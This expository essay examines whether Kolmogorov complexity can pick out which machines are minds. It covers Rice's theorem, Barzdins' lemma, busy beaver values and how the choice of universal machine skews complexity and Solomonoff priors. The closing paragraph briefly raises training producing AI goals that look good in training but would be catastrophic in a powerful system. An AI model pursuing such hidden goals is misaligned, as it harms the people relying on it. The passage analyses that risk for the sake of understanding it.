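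An OpenAI model may have found a stronger bound in a paper on multiplying matrices, which OpenAI published on 24 November 2026. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that one step in the proof concerned a different problem, checking whether a list contains duplicates. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the step implies that any circuit for this problem needs at least n(log n)^a gates, where a is a positive constant. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Zamir thinks this could matter more than the matrix result. Fakti says independent specialists still have to verify the bound. Even if it holds, it is far below 2^n/n.

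A program could find a hard function by trying every small circuit and seeing which functions are left over, but this would take far too long for all but the smallest n. With property tables, even unlimited time would not be enough, because no program can take any N and print a table of N bits with no description shorter than N − 10 bits. If one could, the program and the number N would together describe the table in about log N bits plus a constant, which is less than N − 10 once N is large.

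This resembles Berry's paradox, which Bédard discusses. "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" seems to describe that number in nineteen syllables. Similarly, "the first table with no short description" looks like a short description, but no program can use it to find the table, because the program would have to determine which short programs will never print anything.

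A table filled in by coin tosses is almost always incompressible, but we cannot prove that any particular long table is. Chaitin used the Berry paradox to show that every sound system of axioms whose proofs a program can check has a limit L such that it cannot prove that any specific string has complexity above L.

### Counting possible minds

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky used an informal counting argument to warn against general claims about minds. A claim that every mind that can be specified in a trillion bits or less does something has about 2^1,000,000,000,000 ways to be wrong, and a claim that at least one of them does it has as many ways to be right. He concluded that we should avoid saying that all minds or no minds do something, and that almost any consistent property we can imagine belongs to some possible mind.

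His figure counts designs, and those designs have an even larger number of properties. We do not know how many of the designs are minds, but the number could easily be enormous. If one mind had a code of half a trillion bits, we could fill the remaining half trillion bits with arbitrary memories and obtain about 2^500,000,000,000 variants.

Yudkowsky's warning is right for arbitrary properties. If we toss a coin for each mind to decide whether it has a property, the probability that twenty minds all have it is less than one in a million. But this calculation assumes that the tosses are independent, and the features of real designs are not independent. Variants of one mind that differ only in a few memories probably behave alike in most respects, so examining a billion of them might tell us little more than examining one.

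A feature may also follow from what it means to be a mind. If we have independent reasons to think that a mind must respond to its surroundings, for instance, then every mind does so, however many there are. Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that anything lacking the feature is "by definition" not a mind, and he treats it as an evasion, which it is if we change the definition whenever someone finds a counterexample.

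The argument gives us good reason not to generalise from the minds we know. As Yudkowsky points out, humans share a brain architecture, so billions of people are a narrow sample of possible minds. But we cannot show that a particular generalisation is false just by counting possible minds. For example, the generalisation that a mind has a description of at most a trillion bits is true of every mind in his collection.

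## Properties that complexity does capture

Nearly every property counted above is effectively a list of coin tosses, and nobody has proposed such a list as a definition of a mind. A defender of complexity can therefore accept the counting argument and reply that the properties people care about are among the rare exceptions. Several theorems support this reply. They show that some properties no algorithm can decide still have very short descriptions, and that sometimes the only useful information a program's code adds to its outputs is an upper bound on complexity.

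### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem seems at first to support the opposing view, since it shows that no nontrivial behavioural property of programs is decidable. The proof shows how to convert any algorithm that decides such a property into one that decides whether programs halt.

Take any nontrivial behavioural property, and suppose that a machine that runs forever on every input lacks it. (If the machine has the property, we can use the opposite property instead, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.) Because the property is nontrivial, some machine A has it. For any program p, we can build a new machine that runs p on a blank tape and then, if p halts, runs A on the new machine's own input. If p halts, the new machine computes the same function as A, so it has the property. Otherwise, it runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property. If we could decide whether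 the new machine has the property, we could therefore decide whether p halts.

No algorithm can decide for every program p whether p halts. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) connects this to the uncomputability of K. If we could decide halting, we could compute K(x) by going through all programs in order of length, skipping those that never halt and running the rest until one outputs x. A short program could then find a long table with no short description, which the argument based on Berry's paradox rules out.

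The theorem does not cover running time, which is not a behavioural property. For example, we can decide whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776 by running it for seven steps, as Hemaspaandra and Rothe point out in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*. However, they describe programs as "completely nontransparent" with respect to behaviour.

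### Barzdins' lemma

An undecidable property can still have a short description. Suppose that eight machines start on a blank tape and behave as follows:

| Machine | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts after | 6 steps | never | 1 step | 21 steps | never | 107 steps | 6 steps | never |

We can never complete this table just by watching the machines run. After 50 steps, four have halted, but we can't tell Machine 6, which will halt later, from Machines 2, 5 and 8, which never will. If we know that exactly five of the eight machines halt, we can run them all side by side until the fifth stops, at step 107, and conclude that the other three will never halt. The number five is enough to produce the whole property table: yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes, yes, no.

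The number of machines that halt is between 0 and 8, so it fits into four bits, half the length of the table. The saving is far larger for longer tables. For the 2,047 machines with codes of up to 10 bits, the number fits into 11 bits, as many as it takes to name one of the machines. For codes of up to 30 bits, 31 bits replace a table of 268 megabytes. In each case, recovering the table also requires a fixed program that runs the machines and counts how many have halted.

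The same method works for any semi-decidable property. We run the algorithm that eventually outputs yes for every machine with the property, and stop when it has found all those among the first N machines, which we can tell from their count. A program that already has N can therefore produce the table for the first N machines from about log N further bits, plus a constant. This result is Barzdins' lemma, which Janis Barzdins published in 1968 in a paper that *Kolmogorov complexity and computably enumerable sets* (2011) cites. The lemma also covers the opposite of any semi-decidable property, because reversing every entry in the table adds only a constant. A combination such as "halts on a blank tape but not on the input 1" needs two counts, one for each part.

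| Property | Bits needed when N is known | For N = 2,147,483,647 |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | a constant | a constant |
| Semi-decidable | at most about log N, plus a constant | 31, plus a constant |
| Chosen by coin tosses | almost always about N | about 2.1 billion |

*Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* notes that the bound for semi-decidable properties rises to 2 log N plus a constant if the description must also specify N. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008) adds that at least one semi-decidable property needs 2 log N bits, minus a constant, for infinitely many values of N.

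No algorithm can supply the count these short descriptions need for every N, because it would then decide the property. Even with the count, we cannot predict how long the last machine will take to halt. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility* shows that for some semi-decidable properties, about log N bits describe the table if we allow unlimited time, but the description has to grow in proportion to the table if the program must finish within a computable time limit, however generous.

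### The fifth busy beaver value

We can replace the count with S(n), the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when started on a blank tape. Once we know S(n), we can decide whether any given n-state machine halts by running it on a blank tape for S(n) steps. If it is still running after that, it will never halt.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that S(5) is 47,176,870, which fits into 26 bits. By Lin and Rado's formula, there are about 6.34 × 10^13 five-state machines, so a table of which ones halt takes about 7.9 terabytes. A short program can reproduce the whole table from the 26-bit number. Blanchard and colleagues use a convention with fewer machines, but they call the difference "consequenceless".

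In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but they could not rule out that another ran longer before halting. In 1990, Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that this number was S(5), the most steps a five-state machine can take before halting. The computer-checked proof appeared in 2024, so the correct number, which takes 26 bits to write, was available for about 35 years before anyone could show that it was correct. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. Knowing S(5), we need to watch only the first 47,176,870 steps to conclude that this machine never halts.

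A busy beaver value can have a short description even when the number is too large to write down. S(6) is greater than a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. But there are only about 2.3 × 10^17 six-state machines, so 58 bits are enough to name the machine that takes longest to halt. A program could run this machine, count its steps and use the result as the time limit for all the other six-state machines.

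The description can be short even when no proof can establish that it is correct. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds one. If these axioms are consistent, the value of S(748) cannot be proved from them. Yet this value can be described in about 17,300 bits plus a constant, by the same reasoning as for six states.

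### Undecidable properties with long tables

An undecidable property need not have an incompressible table, though Buono (2026) infers that it must in the preprint *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model*. Buono claims that for every nontrivial semantic (here, behavioural) property, the number of bits needed to describe the first n entries grows in proportion to n. The proof assumes the contrary and takes a single program that prints the first n entries for every n. This program would decide the property, which Rice's theorem rules out.

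However, every n can have a short description even if no single program works for all n. For halting on a blank tape, the description contains the number of machines that halt, which changes with n. Barzdins' lemma therefore refutes the general claim, because halting on a blank tape is a nontrivial behavioural property and 62 bits plus a constant describe its first two billion entries. The lemma provides a description of fixed length plus a term of order log n, which Buono treats as a contradiction.

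In a later part of the preprint, which Buono labels speculative, the argument has further premises. One is that the property "propagates", meaning that certifying it for one machine has consequences for a whole family of problems. Another is that the set of machines with the property and the set without it are both "nowhere dense". Under Buono's formal definition, we can then extend the beginning of any code so that every machine whose code continues from there lacks the property, and we can also extend it so that every such machine has the property. These conditions contradict each other, because after the first kind of extension, no further extension can lead to a machine with the property.

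In an informal explanation, Buono uses a weaker condition, that no beginning of a code determines whether the machine has the property, and argues that all nontrivial semantic properties meet it. If so, halting on a blank tape meets it too and is still a counterexample. The premise about propagation does not exclude it, because Buono claims that propagation is equivalent to being nowhere dense.

Buono's main example is the property of solving SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If P ≠ NP, no machine can do this, so every entry in the table is "no" and the table has a very short description.

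However, some natural properties have long tables. One example comes from the number Ω, the probability that a prefix-free universal machine halts when each bit of its program is chosen by a coin toss. *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* states that describing the first n bits of Ω takes at least n − log n − 2 log log n bits, minus a constant, even if n is known. For the first million bits of Ω, this is about 999,971 bits, minus the constant.

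We can use Ω to show that "halts on every input" has a long table. By running more and more programs for more and more steps, we get a series of estimates that rise towards Ω, and each bit eventually settles at its true value. For each i, we build a machine that takes a number s as input, computes the estimates from the s-th one onwards, and halts when it finds one whose i-th bit is 1. If the i-th bit of Ω is 1, the machine halts on every input. If it is 0, the estimates eventually all have 0 there, so the machine runs forever on every large enough s.

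The table for "halts on every input" therefore contains the bits of Ω. The machines we have just built differ only in i, so each code can consist of c fixed bits followed by i. Codes of up to n bits then include 2^(n−c) of these machines, and their share of the codes does not shrink as n grows. Any description of the table must be long enough to specify 2^(n−c) bits of Ω, so its length grows in proportion to the table.

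A property definable in four words can thus have a table with no short description. Barzdins' lemma does not apply, because neither this property nor its opposite is semi-decidable. To show that a property such as being a mind is briefly describable, we would therefore need both a short definition and a method for recognising either the machines that have the property or those that lack it.

### Solving the halting problem with a list of complexities

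The complexities of individual strings also contain the answers to undecidable questions, provided that we can look up enough of them. Suppose that we have access to K(x) for every string x and want to know whether a program p of n bits halts. We can proceed as follows:

1. Look up the complexity of every string of 2n bits, and list those with a complexity below 2n.
2. Run all programs shorter than 2n bits side by side until they have printed every string on the list. Let t be the number of steps for which each program has run.
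3. Run p for t steps. If it has not halted by then, it never will.

Step 2 always ends, because each string on the list has a program shorter than 2n bits. To justify step 3, suppose p halts after more than t steps. We could run p, count its steps, run all programs shorter than 2n bits for that many steps, and print the first string of 2n bits that none of them has printed. Those programs have by then printed every string on the list, so this string has complexity at least 2n. But p and a fixed set of instructions describe it in n + c bits, which is less than 2n when n is greater than c. For the finitely many programs of c bits or fewer, we can store the answers.

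We can therefore solve the halting problem with a full list of complexities. We can also decide every semi-decidable property, by checking whether the algorithm that recognises the property ever outputs yes for a given machine. But this method needs far more than the single number K(M). Even for a 20-bit program, step 1 requires looking up the complexities of about a trillion strings.

Step 2 also has no computable bound on its running time. Kummer's procedure, described earlier, avoids this problem because it produces its list of strings within a computable time, after which we only need to look up their complexities.

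An algorithm that can look up which strings are random can solve the halting problem in polynomial time for some universal machines but not others. Earlier work cited by Milovanov shows that this is possible for at least one universal machine. Milovanov constructs another for which no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the halting problem, even if it can look up whether K(x) ≤ k for any x and k.

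The proof concerns the number of strings with complexity at most m. If an algorithm could use complexities to solve the halting problem in polynomial time, it could also find this number in polynomial time by binary search, testing at each step whether there are at least k such strings. Milovanov adds short programs to an ordinary universal machine, choosing their outputs so that every polynomial-time algorithm gets the number wrong for at least one m.

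### What code adds to outputs

We can learn about a function from its outputs or from a program that computes it. The program gives us at least as much information, because we can run it to get the outputs. *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2018) investigates what else the program tells us.

They compare two kinds of algorithm. One can request as many outputs as it likes, f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, but has seen only finitely many of them when it gives an answer. The other receives a program for f. The comparison depends on whether f is total, meaning that it has an output for every input, or may be partial, meaning that the program may run forever on some inputs. It also depends on whether the algorithm must decide a property or only semi-decide it:

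| Functions | Deciding a property | Semi-deciding a property |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | The program adds nothing (Rice) | The program adds nothing (Rice and Shapiro) |
| Total | The program adds nothing (Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield; Ceitin) | The program adds an upper bound on complexity (Friedberg; Hoyrup and Rojas) |

In 1958, Richard Friedberg found a property of total functions that can be semi-decided from a function's program but not from its outputs alone. Hoyrup and Rojas showed that the only extra information the program provides for semi-deciding such properties is an upper bound on K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, which is the complexity of behaviour defined earlier. If an algorithm can semi-decide a property of total functions from their programs, another can do so from their outputs and any number k that is at least K(f). The length of the given program is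 one such number.

In Hoyrup and Rojas's version of Friedberg's example, a function has the property if its output is 0 on every input, or if the first input m with a nonzero output has complexity below log m − 1. For instance, a function has the property if m is 2^1000, because that number has a very short description. Most numbers are not compressible enough, so most functions with a nonzero output lack the property.

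Suppose we have the outputs of f and know that K(f) is at most 10. We check the first 2^12 = 4,096 outputs. If one of them is nonzero, we have found m and can search for a program for it that is shorter than log m − 1 bits. The search succeeds if such a program exists and otherwise continues forever, which is enough for semi-deciding.

If all 4,096 outputs are 0, we can answer yes immediately. Either every output of f is 0, or the first nonzero output comes at some m of at least 4,096. In the second case, log m − 1 is at least 11, while m has a complexity of at most 10, because any program for f also describes m as the first input with a nonzero output. For a general bound k, we check 2^(k+2) outputs. Hoyrup and Rojas use a version of complexity in which m is no more complex than f. With plain K, m can be more complex by up to a constant, which multiplies the number of outputs we have to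 check by a fixed factor.

The upper bound on complexity lets us recognise a property that we could not recognise from outputs alone. An algorithm given only a function's outputs must accept the always-zero function after checking finitely many of them, perhaps a million. It will then also accept a function whose first nonzero output comes later, at an incompressible m, even though that function lacks the property.

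Hoyrup and Rojas prove that a function's outputs and a bound on its complexity are still not equivalent to a program, because no algorithm can always turn them into one. For any program p, consider the function that outputs 0 while p is running and 1 from the step at which p halts. We can calculate an upper bound on this function's complexity from the code of p, and make it large enough to also cover the function that is always 0. Suppose an algorithm could find a program from the outputs and this bound. If every output were 0, it would read finitely many of them and then produce a program for the function that is always 0. If p halted only after those steps, the algorithm would read the same zeros and produce the same program, which would be wrong. So p must halt within those steps or never. We could then decide whether p ever halts by running it for that many steps, which no algorithm can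 do for every p.

For functions that output only 0s and 1s, we can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on a correct program, although we may never know that it has settled.

Hoyrup and Rojas extend the equivalence to several classes of properties beyond the semi-decidable ones. The equivalence fails for some harder tasks, in which an algorithm must compute an infinite object from a partial function rather than just answer yes. They leave open whether it also fails for these tasks when the function is total.

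### Programs that always halt

Some nontrivial behavioural properties become decidable in a language where every program halts. One such language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop begins. Its programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which we can list as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, with repetitions. Rice's theorem does not apply to this language, and we can decide whether f(0) = 7, for example, by running the program. Other properties remain undecidable, including whether the output is 0 on every input.

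*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2018) describes all the decidable properties. Hoyrup measures the complexity of a function by the first position at which it appears on the list. The complexity of a finite series of outputs is the position of the first function whose outputs begin with that series. Unlike K, this second quantity is computable, because we can try f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on until one matches, and every program we run halts.

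A compressibility condition sets a limit on the complexity of the first n outputs, for every n. The limit must be computable, never fall as n increases, and eventually exceed any given number. If we set the limit at n, the condition requires that the first 50 outputs match those of one of the functions f₀ to f₅₀, the first 51 match those of one of f₀ to f₅₁, and so on.

This condition sets a requirement for every n, but we need to check only finitely many of them if we know a position for the function on the list. If the function is f₁₀₀, its first n outputs always match the beginning of f₁₀₀, so their complexity is at most 100. The condition therefore holds whenever n is 100 or more, and only the cases from 0 to 99 are left to check. Outputs alone can never confirm that the condition holds, because however many we have seen, the next one may be so large that none of the permitted functions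 produces it.

Hoyrup proves that every semi-decidable property of these functions is a combination of such conditions. For each such property, an algorithm can list pairs made up of a finite series of outputs and a compressibility condition. A function has the property exactly when, for at least one pair, it begins with those outputs and meets that condition. A property is decidable when both it and its opposite have lists of this kind. The theorem also holds for the functions computable in polynomial time, and for any other class of total functions that an algorithm can list together with their programs.

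One step of the proof shows why a bound on complexity is as useful as the program. Suppose we have the outputs of f and know that f is among f₀ to f₁₀₀. For each of these 101 functions, we wait until either one of its outputs differs from f's, which eliminates it, or the semi-deciding algorithm answers yes for its program. If f has the property, one of these eventually happens for every function, and we then answer yes. If f lacks the property, its own entry on the list never differs from f and never gets a yes, so we wait forever. This method can fail for total functions in general, because some of the candidate programs may run forever without producing an output to compare. Hoyrup and Rojas therefore need a more complicated proof, based on a theorem that lets a program refer to its own code.

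These decidable properties depend on compressibility, but no algorithm can decide whether a function's complexity is at or below a given threshold. Suppose we want to decide whether a function has complexity at most 100, meaning that it is among f₀ to f₁₀₀. For any program p, we can build a primitive recursive function that copies f₀ while p is running and, once p has halted, always outputs a number larger than any of those 101 functions gives for the same input. This function has complexity at most 100 if and only if p never halts, so an algorithm that could decide the threshold would also solve the halting problem.

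## How the choice of universal machine can build a property in

In the counting argument, we fix a universal machine and then count the properties that complexity can determine under it. If we choose the property first, we can always build a universal machine under which complexity determines it, at least for a finite set of Turing machines. Anyone who defends complexity as a measure therefore has to explain why some universal machines are better standards than others.

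### A universal machine made to order

Take a finite set of machines and any property P that at least one of them has. Let m be a number of bits large enough to give each machine with the property its own index. Starting from an ordinary universal machine U, we can build another one, U', that treats its input as follows:

- If the input is a 0 followed by m bits, U' reads those bits as an index and outputs the code of the corresponding machine in P. Any spare indexes repeat the last machine.
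- If the input is m + 2 ones followed by a nonempty program p, U' runs p as U would.
- On any other input, U' runs forever.

U' is universal because it can run any of U's programs unchanged when the row of ones comes before it. Every machine with the property has a program of m + 1 bits. U' can output the code of any other machine only by running one of U's programs, which takes at least m + 3 bits. So K under U' is at most m + 1 for exactly the machines that have the property.

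Suppose there are four machines, and only Machines 2 and 3 have the property. One bit is enough to index them, so m is 1. The programs 00 and 01 output their codes, and 111 goes in front of any program written for U. The last column shows a third universal machine, U'', built in the same way for the opposite property. The complexities under U are made up for the example:

| Machine | Has the property | K under U | K under U' | K under U'' |
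|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | yes | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | yes | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | no | 9 | 12 | 2 |

Under U, Machines 1 and 2 have the same complexity, so no rule based on K can classify both correctly. Under U', the machines with the property are the simplest, and under U'' they are the most complex. If the property is being a mind, one person can claim that minds are simple and another that they are complex, and each can name a universal machine under which the claim is true.

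We can even choose the whole ranking. We put the four machines in any order, let the programs 0, 10, 110 and 1110 output their codes in that order, and put 1111 in front of every program for U. The machines then have complexities 1, 2, 3 and 4. Since no two are equal, K determines all sixteen properties of these machines. The same method works for N machines if the prefix is N ones.

This does not contradict the counting argument, which allows for a constant c in the upper bound on K. Under the machine just described, the print instruction is more than N bits long, so the bound allows more than N values, and a machine's complexity simply identifies which machine it is.

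### Where the definition goes

The list of machines that have the property is now part of U', so U' does not make the property any simpler. An interpreter that runs U' on U must contain this list in some form. A short program could use the interpreter to run U' on every index, collect the codes and print the property table. The interpreter can therefore be shorter than the shortest description of the table by at most a constant plus a term of order log N. For a typical property of 2,047 machines, the interpreter needs roughly 2,000 bits.

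We could rule out such machines by accepting only universal machines close to a standard one. Suppose the interpreters in both directions must be no longer than 300 bits. Fewer than 2^301 universal machines qualify, because each needs its own interpreter. If c is 10 for the standard machine, none of the 2,047 machines has a complexity above 320 under any qualifying universal machine, so each universal machine allows at most 2^321 rules. Together they fix fewer than 2^622 properties, or about one in 10^429 of the total, so the counting argument holds even if we can choose freely among them.

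We can still build a property with a short definition into a universal machine without exceeding the limit. For example, if a 200-bit program could list the minds in any finite set of machines, we could build that program in. Low complexity would then be a reliable sign of a mind, but only because someone had already worked out which machines are minds.

A short definition can also be enough for an infinite set of machines, even if the property is undecidable. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, point out that some universal machines give only even complexities. We can get even lengths by putting 1 or 01 in front of each program, which adds at most two bits. Let E be a universal machine with these complexities, and build a machine V that works as follows:

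- On input 0p, V runs p as E would, treats the output as the code of a machine and runs that machine on a blank tape. V outputs the code only if the machine halts.
- On input 11p, V runs p as E would and outputs the result.

If a machine halts on a blank tape, its complexity under V is one bit more than under E, and therefore odd. Otherwise, only the second route is available, so its complexity is two bits more and therefore even. So a Turing machine halts on a blank tape exactly when its K under V is odd. This does not let us decide halting, because we cannot compute K.

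The same construction works for any semi-decidable property. V's complexities are within four bits of those of an ordinary universal machine, so the choice of language can decide which properties K fixes even when the constant is small. A small constant does limit how much the choice can affect a threshold, because a change of four bits can affect only machines whose complexity is close to the threshold.

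### The dispute over the constant

Defenders of complexity point out that, by the invariance theorem, switching universal machines changes an object's complexity by at most a constant, which Kolmogorov expected to be only hundreds of bits for reasonable machines. He doubted that anyone could choose a universal machine non-arbitrarily, but he concluded that the complexity of a text such as *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. By the same reasoning, if one program's complexity is a thousand bits and another's is a million, the second will be more complex on every reasonable machine.

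The invariance theorem says that a string's complexity under two universal machines differs by at most a constant, which is the same for all strings but depends on the two machines. If we are comparing a finite set of machines, we can choose the universal machine after seeing the set and reverse every comparison. The constant is then larger than the differences we wanted to measure, and a finite set doesn't contain the arbitrarily long strings for which the constant would become negligible.

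In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai asks whether complexity is subjective, since we seem unable to define it without choosing a universal machine. One commenter compares this to calling the time complexity of the sorting algorithm Quicksort subjective because the algorithm does not specify a programming language. The comparison works for claims about how Quicksort's running time grows with the length of the list, because that growth is much the same in every ordinary language. But the claim that a particular machine is complex enough to be a mind is more like the claim that Quicksort takes three seconds, whose truth depends on the language used.

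The complexities that reasonable languages assign may also differ by more than Kolmogorov hoped. Bauwens and colleagues recall that in the days of 8-bit computers, an interpreter for a language such as Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. This suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, although they call the analogy rough. Languages designed for brevity have smaller constants. Tromp's has a universal program of only 425 bits, but in that language a standard inequality for the complexity of a pair of strings still has a constant of 1,876 bits.

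In some applications, even a much smaller constant is too large. Leonid Levin pointed out in 1977 that complexity often appears as an exponent, where we can tolerate a constant of only tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues give the example of testing whether a coin is fair. If 1,000 tosses produce a string with a complexity of 980 bits, the evidence against a fair coin is about as strong as a p-value of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A language that adds 20 bits to the complexity removes that evidence. Bauwens and colleagues therefore see no practical hope of using a specific complexity function as a standard for statistical proof in court.

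Levin proposed a concrete language and thought its complexities would probably differ from those of other natural methods by at most a few hundred bits, perhaps only several tens. He would have liked only a few bits of arbitrariness, but thought this would require a very explicit idea of what makes a measure natural. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody seems to have used his language since.

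A commenter on Wei Dai's post suggests accepting only "natural" universal machines, which can all interpret one another with short programs. Another objects that infinitely many groups of machines meet this condition, and that choosing a group is as arbitrary as choosing a language. A language might need a gigabyte to express NAND, one of the simplest logical operations, and use its short instructions for things that seem complicated to us. Languages like it would also be able to interpret one another with short programs.

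The counting argument still holds despite this objection, because it applies within each group. But the objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use complexity to identify which machines are minds, because two groups can give opposite answers. One commenter is confident that a simple-looking formalism, such as Turing's, is within a few thousand bits of the right one, "whatever that means". That margin may be small enough for comparing programs whose complexities differ by millions of bits. But the commenter assumes that what looks simple to us is a guide to what is simple, and the dispute is about whether anything beyond our own habits supports this assumption.

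### Attempts to remove the choice

One approach is to require more of universal machines. Under the looser of the two definitions in use, which Bauwens and colleagues call optimality, a machine's complexities must exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Under the stricter one, it must also accept the other machine's programs unchanged after a fixed prefix, as universal machines do here.

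For plain complexity, the stricter definition rules out some machines but no complexity functions. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine, some universal machine gives exactly the same complexities. They find a number d such that no shortest program of the optimal machine begins with d zeros. We can then reassign the programs that begin with d zeros to run a universal machine. If d is large enough, none of the new programs is shorter than the shortest existing program for the same output, so no complexity changes.

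Tailoring a machine can also be useful. Suppose a proof repeatedly applies a computable function A, and we want each application to add very little complexity. We can build a new machine that checks the first bit of its input. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest as a program for the old machine, and if the bit is 0, it runs the rest as a program for itself and applies A to the result. Complexities are then at most one bit higher than on the old machine, and applying A adds at most one bit. With ten-bit prefixes, we can do this for a hundred functions at once. One machine can therefore be better than another for a given purpose, but this does not single out one machine as best for every purpose.

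Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tries to average over all universal machines instead. He starts with a problem much like the one above. If we toss a coin a million times, we can build a universal machine that outputs the resulting string when given the one-bit program 0, and otherwise runs an ordinary universal machine's programs after a 1. Given random bits, the new machine outputs this string with probability at least 1/2, while the ordinary machine does so with probability about 2^(−1,000,000).

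The new machine seems unnatural, and Müller proposes measuring this by how hard it is to emulate. The new machine needs only one extra bit to emulate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate the new one. We could weight machines accordingly by taking a random walk through the universal machines. After reading one bit, a machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If both bits lead to universal machines, we toss a coin to choose between them, and if only one does, we choose that one. If the walk settled into visiting each machine a fixed share of the time, these shares would give natural machines more weight than unnatural ones.

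Müller proves that the walk does not settle. He constructs a series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which the i-th machine reads i bits, then acts like an ordinary universal machine if they are all zeros and like the next machine in the series otherwise. The probability of moving along the series is 1/2 at the first step, then 3/4, then 7/8, and the product of these probabilities is about 0.29. A walk that starts at M₁ has at least that probability of following the series forever, so no stable shares exist. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly emulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

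Stable shares exist for some restricted sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to the same universal machine whenever a chosen string appears in the input. But the shares depend on which string and universal machine we choose.

He also argues that any attempt to remove the choice will leave at least one ambiguity, because we can rename the outputs. If we take a suitable set of machines and apply a computable rule that swaps strings to the output of every machine, we get another suitable set. Such a rule could exchange the codes of a few minds with those of a few trivial machines, and we could not use the averages to determine which version was correct.

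Other researchers look for agreement among machines that people already regard as natural. Soler-Toscano and colleagues covered all 26.6 trillion five-state machines in their format, starting each on a blank tape and running it for at most 500 steps. They used symmetries to simulate only 4/11 of the machines and skipped many that could not halt, and the run still took 18 days on 25 processors. The machines produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits.

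They turned these results into complexities using the coding theorem, which relates a string's complexity to the probability that a random program outputs it. Under a prefix-free universal machine, a string with probability q has a complexity within a constant of −log q. For example, about 0.41% of the halting machines output 0000, so its estimated complexity is 7.9 bits.

Four-state machines had produced 1,832 strings, and the new estimates for these differed from the old ones by at most about 5 bits. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Soler-Toscano and colleagues also cite earlier work in which quite different formalisms, such as cellular automata, gave correlated rankings.

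This is the best evidence here that the choice of language matters less in practice than the invariance theorem allows it to. But the four-state and five-state machines share a format, and every four-state machine is also a five-state machine with one unused state. The constant in the coding theorem is also unknown and could be larger than all the estimates.

The 500-step limit causes a smaller problem. In a sample of 12.3 billion machines that ran for up to 5,000 steps, 50 halted after step 500, far more than the exponential curve fitted to the running times predicts. Machines that halt this late are too rare to affect the estimates for common strings, but they could change the estimates for the rarest strings, which come from about one halting machine in a billion.

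None of the strings is longer than 49 bits, and adding a state enormously increases the number of machines, so the method cannot reach programs large enough to be plausible minds. It also compares only formalisms that people designed to be simple, so it cannot justify using those as the standard.

### Predictions and simplicity priors

The choice of universal machine also affects Solomonoff prediction, which uses complexity to predict how a sequence of bits will continue. The method considers a universal machine fed with random bits, and calculates the probability that its output begins with the bits seen so far, followed by a 0 or by a 1. Short programs contribute most to these probabilities, so the method favours simple continuations. After a row of zeros, it may predict a zero with one universal machine and a one with a different machine.

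Defenders reply that the predictions of any two universal machines almost surely converge as the data accumulate. The probabilities are also uncomputable, but defenders say we can use computable approximations. Each reply has some force, but we can't rely on both at once, because the approximations may never converge.

For any computable predictor that assigns probabilities to the next bit, we can construct a sequence in which every bit is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or a 0 if both are equally likely. The first n bits then have a probability of at most 2^(−n), so the whole sequence has probability zero, even though a program can generate it. This is Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument from 1963.

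Another approximation may rule out a different sequence and give this one a positive probability. The convergence theorem then doesn't apply, because it requires that neither predictor rule out anything to which the other gives a positive probability. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that when this condition fails, one of the predictors must give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they see the same evidence. We could avoid this by making all approximations rule out the same sequences, but then none of them could learn those sequences, and Solomonoff prediction was meant to learn any computable pattern.

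So convergence is guaranteed only for methods we can't use. Any complexity we assign to a real program, such as the length of a compressed file, is also a computable approximation. And if we want to know which machines in a fixed set are minds, there may be no further data that would make two languages agree.

A simplicity prior, which gives simpler hypotheses more probability, can depend just as strongly on the language. Suppose we use one to predict which goals an AI system will acquire in training. We represent its goals as a value function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are to the system. Many value functions would lead to good behaviour in training, but some of these would be catastrophic if a powerful system pursued them. We want to know how likely training is to produce one of these catastrophic functions.

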